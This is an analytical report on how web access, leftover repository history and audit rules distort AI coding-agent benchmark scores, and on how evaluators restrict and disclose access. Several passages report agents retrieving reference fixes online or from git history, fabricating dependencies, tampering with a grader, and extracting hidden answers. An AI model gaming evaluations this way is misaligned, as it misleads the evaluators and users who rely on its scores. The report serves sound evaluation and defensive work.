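The smaller gap is poor evidence that Anthropic also sealed its runs. Harness differences of several points are common, so two scores can match even when the access rules differ. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Anthropic's 84.4% for Opus 4.8 is 2.4 points above Cursor's sealed score rather than below it, and its 80.5% for Opus 4.7 matches Cursor's sealed score to a tenth of a point. On SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic's 69.2% is within a point of the 68.5% that AWS measured with the network off and the later history still in the sandbox.

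The missing condition also affects how much better the new model looks than the old one. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 beats Opus 4.7 by 6.4 points in Cursor's open runs, by 3.9 in Anthropic's and by 1.6 in Cursor's sealed runs. With 300 tasks, the 1.6-point gap could be due to chance.

Anthropic describes SWE-Bench Pro as having "no public ground-truth leakage". If this claim covers what an agent can find during the test, it is wrong for the public tasks, because Cursor's auditor saw Opus 4.8 find the accepted fix online in 57% of its runs. Anthropic may be repeating the benchmark designers' argument about training data. The only safeguard described in the card for its SWE-bench scores is a screen for memorization, which addresses training contamination but not run-time leakage.

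### What publishers disclose about SWE-bench runs

The table below lists the rules that publishers have documented for SWE-bench variants. Some publishers marked "Not stated" may have closed the network without mentioning it.

| Publisher | Runs | Network | Later history | Search tools | Transcript audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified | Closed | Removed | None in its own harness | Not stated |
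| Center for AI Safety | SWE-Bench Pro | Five GitHub addresses blocked | Hidden until grading | None | Published examples of lookups; no routine audit stated |
| Scale AI leaderboard | SWE-Bench Pro | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Memorization screening only |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 system card | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
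| DeepSeek | V4-Pro-0813 on coding-agent tasks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Two evaluators that don't build frontier models have the clearest access rules, but the rules of one of them, Epoch AI, still leave a gap. Epoch AI also publishes results from Claude Code and Codex, the model developers' own coding products, and doesn't state whether it turned off any search tools that run on the developers' servers. Closing the sandbox's network wouldn't block those tools.

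For Scale AI's leaderboard, the Center for AI Safety reports that SWE-agent, the harness behind the original results, resets each repository to the right commit but does not remove any history. Later commits were therefore probably present in the repositories used for at least the older entries.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that its evaluations ran "in an offline setting" unless noted, but this doesn't establish that the model had no network access on SWE-bench. AI developers also use "offline" for tests run outside the live product, and the same card describes a protein-binding test in which the model had a browser.

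The DeepSeek row is based on LLM Reference, whose notes on the model card list the harness (DeepSeek's own, in a minimal mode), the effort level (maximum) and the sampling settings. These details help anyone trying to reproduce the run, but they don't cover what the agent could access.

Despite this omission, Anthropic documents access for other benchmarks in the same card. It states that agents had no internet access on ProgramBench, which asks them to rebuild a program from its compiled version. For BrowseComp, it lists 14 blocked address patterns and a filter that rejects any page containing the benchmark's name. This is an improvement on the Opus 4.6 card, which did not include the BrowseComp list. Anthropic seems to treat web access as part of the method for a search benchmark but as an implementation detail for a coding benchmark, even though agents can look up answers on both.

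### How trackers lose the condition

There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, is an example of a tracker that ranks models wrongly from correct scores. Its list for Humanity's Last Exam puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 first with 54.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 second with 46.9%. The list's "Conditions" column contains only "CoT" (the model reasoned in writing before answering) and "Pass@1" (one attempt), with no mention of tools.

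Kimi's 54.0% is a score with tools. Zoom lists the same figure on its tools-only leaderboard and traces it to Moonshot's launch post. Opus 4.7's 46.9% is a score without tools, as Anthropic confirms, and its score with tools is 54.7%. When both models are scored with tools, Opus 4.7 leads by 0.7 points instead of trailing by 7.1. That lead is well within the margin of error, so the two models are best treated as tied.

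At least two other rows near the top have the same problem. This table compares the listed scores to the with-tools scores that Anthropic and Zoom published.

| Model | Score in the mixed list (%) | What it measures | Score with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.0 | With tools | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9 | No tools | 54.7 |
| Grok 4 Heavy | 44.4 | With tools | 44.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | No tools | 51.4 |
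| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | No tools | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.8 | With tools, text-only questions | 40.8 |

The list gives 44.4% for both Grok 4 Heavy with tools and Gemini 3.1 Pro without them. With tools, Gemini scores 7 points higher. The list also gives the ordinary Grok 4 its score without tools, 25.4%, which is 19 points below Grok 4 Heavy. Grok 4 scores 38.6% with tools, so most of that gap comes from the difference in tool access.

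The tracker marks DeepSeek's row "Verified", and the score does match one that Zoom traces to DeepSeek's paper. However, that score covers only the text questions, and the model used tools. Checking a score against its source doesn't help much if the tracker omits the label describing these conditions.

A tracker can avoid this mistake by keeping separate lists. LLM Reference has different pages for scores with tools, without tools and with extra parallel computation. But 11 of the 16 rows in its with-tools list give the harness as "Not recorded". The third entry, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, has a fuller record that includes terminal and browser tools, a blocklist of four sites, and o3-mini as the judge. The top entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro at 70.0%, includes effort and sampling settings but not tools.

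Zoom goes further by separating the full exam from the text-only questions and adding a badge where a developer mentions filtering out leaked answers. It warns that a missing badge doesn't prove the developer did no filtering, and that a developer who blocked only Hugging Face would get the badge without solving the problem.

Its two lists also show why a fixed correction can't convert one kind of score into the other. Dropping the image questions raises Kimi K2.6's score by 1.5 points, from 54.0% to 55.5%, but raises Grok 4 Heavy's by 6.3 points, from 44.4% to 50.7%.

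Even Zoom's careful list combines configurations that Anthropic tested separately. Its single row for "Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5" shows 64.5%, which is Mythos 5's score. Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards, has 63.8% in OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra. The difference is small, but a customer using Fable 5 would be reading the result of a different configuration.

Scale AI runs the models on its SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard itself, so it has more control over the setup than these trackers do, but the board still combines at least three setups. Some models had up to 250 turns (steps in which the agent acts and sees the result) and no spending cap. Others, in grayed-out rows, had 50 turns and a spending cap. The top five, which Scale marks with an asterisk, ran in a newer harness called mini-swe-agent.

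GPT-5.2 scores 29.9% on this board, about 12 points below the older GPT-5. A turn cap or a lower effort setting could explain the gap better than a decline in ability. Scale discloses the mixed conditions on the page with gray shading and asterisks, but these are easily lost when another site copies the numbers.

### Comparison tables in launch posts

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a table comparing the new model's scores with its rivals'. The developer runs its own models but takes many of the other scores from elsewhere, so the table combines results from separate experiments, though it looks like the results of one.

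OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra combines scores from different sources. OpenAI ran the GPT models itself, and it also ran the Claude models on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. The OSWorld 2.0 team reproduced the Claude results on its benchmark, which tests computer use. Other Claude figures match those in Anthropic's system cards, including the 63.6% for Opus 5 on Humanity's Last Exam.

OpenAI describes access conditions well in some of its footnotes. In one, it explains that the OSWorld tasks are a subset that works without the internet, and that the Claude scores use the official settings instead of Anthropic's modified tasks. In another, it discloses that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran without a six-hour time limit on ExploitGym, a hacking test. OpenAI believes this made little difference because both models are fast, but it doesn't state whether the Claude models had the limit.

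The two rows where web access matters most, Humanity's Last Exam and BrowseComp, have no such footnotes. On BrowseComp, the table lists 91.5% for Astra and 90.8% for Opus 5, but it doesn't mention a search engine, a blocklist or what OpenAI did with leaked answers. The gap is about nine questions, roughly as much as the choice of audit rule changed Opus 4.6's score.

OpenAI also reports the maximum score at any effort setting, whereas Anthropic's standard method for Opus 4.8 was to average five trials at a fixed setting. Taking the highest of several noisy results raises a score slightly even if effort has no effect. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it applied the same rule to the rival models it tested.

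For some rows, readers can infer the access conditions from the benchmark's rules. Epoch AI says DeepSWE runs agents in sandboxes without internet access and uses the same harness for every current entry. OpenAI's table includes version 1.1 of DeepSWE but doesn't mention these conditions. If OpenAI's figures came from runs under the benchmark's rules, that row is one of the cleaner comparisons in the post, and Astra and Opus 5 are effectively tied on it, 0.4 points apart. The table has no SWE-bench row.

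Anthropic's tables also mix access conditions. For the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic extended its BrowseComp blocklist, changed how the harness condensed earlier work, and reran its older models under the new rules, which made the Claude scores comparable with each other. But the figures for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came from their developers or from public leaderboards, so the new blocklist didn't apply to them.

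The rerun also left Opus 4.7 with two published BrowseComp scores. OpenAI listed 79.3% when it launched GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's later card reports 79.8%. The half-point difference is trivial, but it doesn't show that the longer blocklist had no effect, because Anthropic changed other settings at the same time and a gain from those could have offset a loss from blocking leaks.

Anthropic used a better practice in its launch post for Opus 5.5. The public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, lists Opus 5 at 30.0%. Anthropic also ran Opus 5 in its own setup, got 29.0%, and reported both scores. Two scores for the same model give readers some idea of how closely the setups agree. This makes the comparison with the leaderboard's other results much more credible, though it doesn't validate the GPT-6 Astra score, which Anthropic took from OpenAI.

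### Did SWE-Bench Pro scores really rise by 57 points?

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI doesn't specify the models, harnesses or access conditions for either score.

According to Deng and colleagues, the starting figure was GPT-5's score when Scale AI launched the benchmark in 2025, and it was the highest at the time. But Scale AI had limited those runs to 50 turns and $2 per task, and soon acknowledged that these limits had reduced the models' performance. With 250 turns and no spending cap, GPT-5 at high effort scored 36.3% in the first results Deng and colleagues posted, and Scale AI's leaderboard now lists it at 41.8%.

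So GPT-5 gained 18.5 points without a change of model, about a third of the 57-point rise. Some of GPT-5's gain may come from the effort setting, because Scale labels the later run "High" and doesn't give the setting for the first.

The end point of OpenAI's trend appears to be Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own harness, according to a June 2026 ranking on the site Wombatech. The date fits, as Fable 5 came out that month. GPT-5.4 then had the best score on Scale's board, at 59.1%. The trend therefore begins with a restricted run by the benchmark's designers and ends with a developer's run of its own model.

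Other pairs of figures give very different increases. The private-code score for Muse Spark 1.1 comes from Morph, a tracker that lists Scale's results separately from developer-reported ones.

| Start | End | Rise (points) | What changed besides the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with 50 turns, 23.3% | Developer's figure, 80.3% | 57.0 | Harness, turn and cost limits, possibly access |
| GPT-5 with 250 turns, 41.8% | Developer's figure, 80.3% | 38.5 | Harness, possibly access |
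| GPT-5 with 250 turns, 41.8% | Muse Spark 1.1 on Scale's board, 61.5% | 19.7 | Harness |
| Opus 4.1 on private code, 17.8% | Muse Spark 1.1 on private code, 51.5% | 33.7 | Probably harness and limits |

The third row probably understates progress because Scale's board has no results for the newest Claude models. The fourth row is the most useful for judging whether agents simply learned to look up answers, because the fixes for private code aren't on the web. The best score there nearly tripled. Looser limits may explain some of that increase, but they seem unlikely to explain most of it.

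AWS's runs support the same conclusion. With the network off, Opus 5 scored 79.5% on the public tasks, close to the 80.3% in OpenAI's trend. A mid-2026 model could therefore reach that level without the web, though leftover history or memorized fixes may have helped. Much of the rise was real progress, but nobody has measured how much, which would require running the 2025 and 2026 models in one harness under the same access conditions.

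OpenAI's own audit is another reason to be careful with the 80.3%. Its automated pipeline flagged 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and its human reviewers counted 249. A score of 80.3% means the model passed about 587 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the pipeline's count, or 105 by the reviewers' count.

Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. These make up 4.1% of the benchmark by the pipeline's count and 9.4% by the reviewers'. Even if all of these were solved, at least 26 to 36 other solved tasks have misleading instructions or tests that require details missing from the instructions. An agent could pass these tasks by guessing what the developers did, since a strict test still accepts some reasonable solutions. It could also pass by remembering the reference fix or looking it up. We can't tell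 which happened from the totals, but transcripts of those tasks would be a good place to start.

The four main categories of flaws OpenAI found all concern the tests or the instructions, not what an agent could look up during a run. OpenAI also retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro because of the broken tasks, without mentioning the leftover history or the open web.

### Practical reasons and incentives

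An evaluator who closes the network has to supply each project's packages some other way, and some tests won't run at all. Epoch AI leaves out 16 SWE-bench Verified tasks, partly because some tests need the network. It notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An evaluator may leave the network open just so that every task runs.

Old environment images can also lead people to mix access conditions by accident. The Center for AI Safety warns that the official SWE-Bench Pro images on Harbor may still have the leaks it fixed in its own version. Someone who downloads the official package and follows the instructions could publish an open-history score without knowing it.

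There is also a reasonable argument for quoting competitors' own numbers, since a developer that runs a competitor's model in an unfamiliar harness may get an unfairly low score. The Center for AI Safety found that GPT models did better in OpenAI's Codex than in a plain terminal harness, with gaps ranging from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. Quoting OpenAI's published score avoids this problem, but that score reflects whatever access conditions OpenAI used.

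The Center tried to reproduce OpenAI's results by running three GPT models in Codex on its own restricted version of SWE-Bench Pro. This attempt gives a rough idea of how much those conditions might matter for GPT models.

| Model | OpenAI's figure (%) | Center's run in Codex (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 50.7 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 52.1 | 0.3 |

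All three came out lower, as they would if open access had helped in OpenAI's runs. But the differences are small, and chance or hardware could explain much of them. They are also far smaller than the 14 to 21 points that Cursor measured for Opus 4.8 and Composer. If access inflated OpenAI's figures for these models, it probably did so only slightly.

Developers have an obvious incentive to report high scores, since they use these tables to sell models, but the evidence that they deliberately choose conditions that leak answers is weak. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.8 is the lowest of the three at the start of this section, and the company has lowered some of its own scores after finding leaks. In OpenAI's table, Astra scores below three Claude models on Humanity's Last Exam. Jain does not consider Composer's 74.7% a reliable score, although it is the one that would help Cursor most.

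A more plausible problem is that publishers look harder for errors that make scores too low. Scale AI's handling of SWE-Bench Pro fits this pattern. On October 3, soon after the launch, it announced new runs without the limits that had held models back. Users also reported the leftover history within months of the launch, but agents could still exploit it in 2026. Raising a turn limit is much easier than rebuilding 731 environments, which take up 2.3 terabytes in the Center for AI Safety's version. But developers also have more reason to read the transcripts after an unexpectedly low score than after an unexpectedly high one, when they may never open them.

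## What does each way of restricting access fix, and what does it cost?

Evaluators have seven main ways to stop agents from looking up existing fixes, or to deny them credit when they do. Each one blocks only some of the ways agents can find these fixes, so most evaluators combine several. The stricter measures also remove things programmers normally use.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
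|---|---|---|---|
| Removing later history | Reading the fix in the sandbox's repository | The web, package releases, memorized fixes | Very little, if earlier history stays |
| Allow-list of package registries | Visits to code-hosting sites and other web pages | Newer releases of the project, provider-run search, memorized fixes | No manuals or forums |
| Lock that leaves only the model's address reachable | All downloads from inside the sandbox | Provider-run search, leftover files, memorized fixes | Some tasks lack packages they need |
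| Blocklist | Visits to known copies of the fix | Unknown copies, memorized fixes | Constant upkeep |
| Written instructions | Lookups by agents that comply | Lookups by agents that don't | The score partly measures compliance |
| Transcript audit with regrading | Credit for lookups that the auditor notices | Missed lookups, unspoken recall | Review work and some wrong marks |
| New or private tasks | Recall of memorized fixes, at least at first | Fixes in leftover history, or online if the fix is public | Outsiders can't check private tasks |

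### Removing later history

Epoch AI deletes only the later history, which a programmer could not have read while the bug was still open. Cursor and the Center for AI Safety replace the whole history with a single commit. Keeping earlier commits makes the task closer to real work, because they can explain why a piece of code exists. Replacing the whole history is easier to get right, because the evaluator doesn't have to find every tag and stored commit that leads to later code.

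A cruder approach is to ban the commands that display history. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) disables two of them where the agent's settings allow it. Where they don't, it counts a successful run as failed if the transcript contains either command.

This rule would penalize a lot of ordinary work. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes an audit of 339 solutions at Superconductor, a company that makes a workspace for coding agents. Every agent had run version-control commands, most often the one that lists past commits, but only 49 had retrieved the reference solution. Cleaning the repository also prevents agents from retrieving the solution this way, without failing those that used the commands for ordinary work.

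### Closing the network

An allow-list is safer than a blocklist when the evaluator overlooks a site. With an allow-list, the agent can't reach the site and may miss a useful page, but with a blocklist, it can reach the site and may find the answer there.

Package registries are the weak point of Cursor's allow-list, which Jain calls a "best-effort control". An evaluator could improve it by serving only package versions published before the fix, or by installing everything in advance and blocking access to the registries too.

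CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* sets different rules for different kinds of test. CAISI now runs coding evaluations fully offline because it found that agents mostly used the internet to install packages. It allows package installation and access to some listed sites on hacking challenges, where it had also seen agents read documentation and consult a database of factored numbers for legitimate reasons.

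### How the SWE-Bench Pro V2 protocol works

Dan and colleagues use a stricter lock, with separate network rules for each phase of a run.

1. **Setup.** The network is open while the harness prepares the sandbox. The task's image contains no later history with the fix.
2. **Agent work.** The sandbox can reach only the model's own address. The evaluators also turn off web tools that run outside the sandbox, including the search functions in Claude Code and Codex.
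3. **Submission.** The harness stops the agent after 49 minutes and saves its changes to the project as a patch, which is a list of edits.
4. **Grading.** The harness applies the patch to a fresh copy of the original image and runs the hidden tests there. The network is open again, because 32 tasks download packages during testing. If the result differs from a grade taken in the agent's own sandbox, the harness grades the patch twice more in fresh copies and uses the majority of the three clean results.

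Closing a sandbox's network doesn't stop web tools that run outside the sandbox, and these tools are easy to overlook. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), researchers disabled web search in Codex, then found that a second search tool was still available. Agents had tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs, or 0.18%.

Those researchers couldn't repeat every run, so they excluded all five blocks of runs that contained an attempt, whatever the outcome of the task. This discarded many clean runs, but dropping only the 15 runs with an attempt might have removed mostly tasks on which agents got stuck.

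The fresh copy in the last step fixes a weakness in the original grader, which ran in the sandbox the agent had just used and restored the test files but not other programs. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could pass by tampering with a program the grader relied on, without editing any source code.

Closing the network also led some agents to fabricate dependencies they could not download. These solutions passed in the agents' own sandboxes but failed in the clean copies, because the fabricated files weren't part of the patch. The paper mentions only a handful of cases, so they would barely have changed the scores. Still, an evaluator who closes the network should also regrade in a clean environment.

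Clean grading can't detect a fake dependency inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues also audit the patches. Opening the network for grading carries a small risk because the tests run code the agent wrote. The risk seems worth taking, since the alternative is to drop or rebuild the 32 tasks.

A score under this protocol measures what an agent can do with the code, the installed packages and what its model learned in training. In November 2026, Gui reported that nearly every model tested in a sealed environment still looked for existing fixes.

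### Keeping the web open with a blocklist

Some tasks require information from outside the repository, so a closed network would partly defeat their purpose. *BeyondSWE* (2026) includes tasks that may depend on related projects, specialized scientific knowledge, or guides for upgrading a dependency. Its search setup gives the agent a search tool and a page reader, and blocks pages and files that would reveal the solution.

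The blocklist covers shell commands as well as search results. The researchers also run similar setups with and without the search tools, which shows how much outside information helps when the agent can't look up the fix directly.

A blocklist works best when the answer is available in few places. Superconductor blocked GitHub and its storage addresses, cleaned the later history, and reran the affected tasks. Rajendhran found no trace of the reference solutions in the new transcripts. But Superconductor had built the benchmark from its own code, which probably existed in few other places. A popular public project also has mirrors, package releases and archived pages, all of which an evaluator has to find and block.

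### Telling the agent not to look

Ludwig and colleagues tested written instructions and a closed network, separately and together. In the instructions, they told agents to write an original solution from the current repository, listed the forbidden sources, and warned that they would discard any solution based on outside help. These are the pass rates on SWE-bench Multilingual, averaged over three runs.

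| Model | Open network (%) | Open network, instruction (%) | Closed network (%) | Closed network, instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.6 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 73.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 79.0 |

Although it was only a few lines long, the instruction lowered scores about as much as closing the network did. After Ludwig and colleagues added it, the judges found no successful web lookups, even though the network was still open.

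The warning against recalling code also seemed to reduce recall from memory, which no network rule can do. With the network open, the share of runs in which the judges saw a model successfully use remembered code fell from 13–21% to 4–9%. However, the judges detected recall mainly by reading the model's written reasoning, and a warned model might still recall code without mentioning it.

The paper's claim that the instruction virtually eliminated passes that relied on shortcuts looks too strong. In 100 Qwen runs with the instruction and an open network, human annotators counted 33 successful shortcuts, while the judges counted 10. The sample favored tasks whose outcomes varied between conditions, so 33% doesn't estimate the rate across all runs.

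All three models complied well, but others may not. CAISI warns that if some models are more likely to ignore or exploit unclear rules, their scores partly reflect that tendency. It therefore recommends stating only rules the evaluator will enforce, and checking transcripts for violations.

The wording of a rule also determines what the score measures. On CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, CAISI used to forbid agents from looking up any further details of the flaw. But human researchers would normally download the affected program's source code, so the new rule allows that and forbids only looking up published analyses and attack code. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms in CAISI's transcript reviews.

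### Finding lookups afterwards

In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, CAISI used language models as reviewers because it had too many transcripts for people to read them all. The models were more reliable when they were given the intended solution. CAISI also told them whether each attempt had passed, because they struggled to work this out themselves.

Cursor withheld that information to avoid biasing its auditor. Evaluators can get both advantages by giving the reviewer the reference fix, asking only whether the agent retrieved it, and adding the test results afterwards.

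Comparing each submission with the reference fix takes less effort and needs no transcripts. A post by SWE-bench (2025) describes a script that removes comments and other incidental differences, then looks for exact matches. This can flag suspicious submissions, but two programmers may write the same one-line fix independently, and an agent can rewrite what it copied. Of the 49 agents that retrieved a solution at Superconductor, 17 used it without copying it directly, so an exact-match check would probably have missed them.

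### New and private tasks

Only tasks that the model has never seen can rule out memorized fixes. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) measured how much models remembered of SWE-bench Verified by revealing each bug report piece by piece, before the model had access to the code. Every model tested showed clear signs of leaked data on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure seems to include cases where the model named only the right files or functions, which it could sometimes have inferred from the report. On more than 18% of tasks, models recalled the code change itself or details of the tests, which are much harder to infer.

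New tasks can also reduce what an agent finds online. *SWE-Journey* (2026) compares tasks from public projects with tasks its researchers synthesized. The four models that searched most often scored 23 to 40 points higher on the public tasks. Models that rarely searched scored about the same on both sets or did worse on the public tasks, so the public tasks probably weren't just easier.

DeepSWE, which uses original tasks, gave a similar result in the NVIDIA study. With an open network and the ordinary prompt, judges marked 3% to 8% of DeepSWE runs as passes that relied on a shortcut, compared with 36% to 72% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Agents still attempted shortcuts in 56% to 89% of DeepSWE runs, so original tasks mainly reduced how often the attempts succeeded.

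A new benchmark built from real code changes doesn't have this protection. Snorkel AI (2026), which maintains Senior SWE-Bench, calls leaked solutions "an inherent challenge" of using real-world data. It found signs that the model recognized the benchmark in 49% of Claude Fable 5's trials and 16.7% of Opus 4.8's, and reports that this recognition often coincides with a search for leaked solutions.

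Jain prefers private code partly because agents can then use their normal tools. But at Superconductor, agents found the company's own solutions in leftover history and on its GitHub pages. The top-ranked agent, Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting in Cursor's harness, fell to eighth place after the company blocked access to both.

That ranking covers only ten tasks, so chance could explain many of the smaller changes in it. The Grok agent's fall has a clear cause, though, because seven of its solutions had relied on the reference fixes. Other researchers can't check a ranking based on private tasks, and Superconductor and Cursor both have a commercial interest in promoting such tests.

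### Is open access more realistic?

A score measured without internet access may understate how useful an agent would be in practice. Programmers search the web every day, and an agent that searches well is more useful than one that can't. Some work also requires downloads. Jain accepts that broad access may be part of the task when a benchmark tests how agents use the context of a real codebase. CAISI notes that full internet access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities.

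CAISI replies that an agent doing real work can't "peek ahead" at someone else's solution to its problem. Both arguments are right about some kinds of access, and it helps to test them on specific cases.

Blocking an agent from reading the manual for a library that the project uses makes the test less realistic, because the manual existed before the bug report and any programmer would consult it. Today's manual may describe behavior that the fix introduced, but an evaluator can avoid this by putting the version from the time of the bug report in the sandbox.

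Installing a newer package release is harder to judge. Upgrading another library is good engineering if the version that solves the problem came out before the bug report. But an agent that installs a later release of the project it is repairing, as a model did in CAISI's runs, gets code that didn't exist when the bug was open. Blocking all packages would stop both, while a package registry with a date cutoff would stop only the second.

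A test of solving new bugs should not give agents access to the merged fix itself. Finding an existing solution is a valuable skill, since programmers often meet problems that somebody else has already solved. But a benchmark that combines this skill and solving new bugs in one score can't predict how an agent will do when there is no solution to find.

A good general rule is to allow whatever a programmer could have used when the bug was reported. Nobody can recreate the whole web as it was on that date, so evaluators have to approximate it with stored documentation, package versions available at the time and a blocklist.

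A sealed run probably loses more realism on some benchmarks than on others. After Ludwig and colleagues used an instruction to suppress lookups, giving agents internet access changed scores on SWE-bench Multilingual by only +0.3, +0.3 and −2.1 points. This suggests that manuals and forums add little on those tasks. But the instruction also told agents not to seek outside "hints or information", so it may have discouraged legitimate research too.

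With the ordinary prompt, DeepSWE scores were 1.5 to 4.4 points higher when the network was open. Those gains include some shortcuts, and with 113 tasks they could also be due to chance. Restricting access therefore seems to sacrifice little realism for ordinary bug fixes, though the loss could be large for tasks like those in *BeyondSWE*.

### Three ways to count a retrieved answer

When an audit finds that an agent retrieved an answer, the evaluator has to decide how to score the task. Suppose an agent passes 85 of 100 tasks in an open run, retrieving the answer on 40 and solving the other 45 without it. The evaluator then reruns those 40 tasks with the leak blocked, and the agent passes 26.

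| How the evaluator counts the 40 retrieved answers | Calculation | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As passes | (45 + 40) / 100 | 85 |
| As failures | 45 / 100 | 45 |
| By the result of the rerun | (45 + 26) / 100 | 71 |

Counting tasks where the agent used a lookup as failures is simple and discourages lookups, but it assumes the agent couldn't have solved any of those tasks by itself, which the rerun tests.

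Some evaluators discard the affected tasks instead, which would give a score of 45 out of 60, or 75%. This assumes the agent would have done equally well on the discarded tasks. Agents often search because they are stuck, so those tasks may well be harder than the rest.

The rule for scoring cheating attempts can change a result greatly. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The attempts included extracting hidden answers and other exploits. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

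CAISI suggests discarding samples with violations when violations are rare, and having the grader mark those samples as failures when violations are common. The choice has little effect on the score when violations are rare, but when they are common, marking all the affected samples as failures could make the score much too low, as in the example.

Reruns also have a less obvious bias in the other direction, because they give the agent a second chance only on the tasks where it got stuck. For example, an agent might have a 50% chance of solving each of ten tasks on its own, and look up the fix whenever it gets stuck. It solves about five and looks up the other five. In the rerun, it solves about half of those, for a total of about 7.5, whereas a sealed run of all ten would average 5.

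This bias is negligible when an evaluator reruns only a few questions, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp. When an agent has retrieved dozens of answers, rerunning the whole benchmark with the leak blocked is better.

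## What should a report state so that scores can be compared?

During its 2025 transcript review, CAISI noticed that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting, and the scores alone did not show which one an evaluator had used, so CAISI had to work this out from transcripts the others had posted.

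### What existing guidance asks for

CAISI therefore recommends that benchmark developers document which tools and resources agents should have, including internet access, and which rules belong in the prompt. It also wants evaluators to share transcripts, at least for a representative part of the benchmark. Evaluators who can't share them could instead describe their configuration and how they checked the transcripts for cheating.

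This covers the network rule and the audit method. CAISI doesn't list the version of the environment images, the state of the repository history or the date of a blocklist, though "configuration" could include them. CAISI suggests ways to treat runs that broke the rules, but doesn't ask evaluators to report which one they chose or how many runs it affected. Jain is even vaguer, asking teams only to make the setup clear when they report results.

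CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards institute, which has since drafted broader guidance called AI 800-2. CAISI opened the draft for comment from January to March 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance is voluntary, applies to agents as well as plain models, and has a section on reporting results.

NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, then built on the draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings, and to keep full logs. Its examples of settings are inference options, prompt templates and scoring, and it doesn't list the network rule among them. It recommends turning off internet access where a test doesn't need it, but it excludes agent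 evaluations from its scope and refers readers to the NIST draft and other documents for sandbox configuration.

To catch a model that a provider is serving badly, NAAIMES suggests checking that early results roughly match the developer's published scores. This check could backfire on agent benchmarks. An evaluator who blocks internet access and scores 14 points below a published result from a run that allowed it might look for a serving fault that doesn't exist, or restore access to make the scores match.

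NAAIMES also holds that grading should always be the same for every model, but that prompts and settings may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Access conditions should be the same for every model too, because a model can find the answer on the open web, whereas a prompt that suits the model brings out an ability it already has.

Another NIST document, AI 800-3, proposes statistical models that often measure a score's uncertainty more precisely. This helps when scores are close together, but a narrower margin of error doesn't make a score from an open run comparable with one from a sealed run.

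Two checklists are meant for people who build benchmarks. The older is the Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu, Jin and colleagues. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), it requires task validity (only an agent with the intended ability can solve the task) and outcome validity (a pass means the agent solved the task). A task lacks task validity if the agent can reach the answer.

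The Agent-Eval Checklist has 30 yes-or-no questions based on eight kinds of design flaw. These include reference solutions that the agent can reach, in a local file or at a public address, and excessive permissions, such as unrestricted internet access. These are the right things to check before release, but an evaluator can still take a benchmark that passed every question and run it with the network open. The report therefore also needs to state what access the agent had in that particular run.

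Shared formats for publishing results are the natural place to state access rules. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines benchmark descriptions, run data and model details into one record. It flags results as hard to reproduce based mainly on five settings: temperature, another sampling setting, the output limit, the prompt template and the reasoning setting. None of these settings shows whether the agent could reach the web.

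Even these basic settings are rarely reported in full. Across about 102,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one. Where a developer and an outside party both reported a result, the outside parties filled in 16.6% of the fields and the developers none. Only one party reported a score for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, so readers can seldom check a score against a second source.

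### A minimum access statement

The eight fields below are a synthesis rather than an existing standard. Each corresponds to a failure that evaluators have run into.

| Field | What to state | Error that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and image version | Release, number of tasks, version of the stored environments | Treating runs from before and after a repair as the same test |
| Network rule for each phase | What the sandbox could reach during setup, the agent's work and grading | Taking an open run for a closed one |
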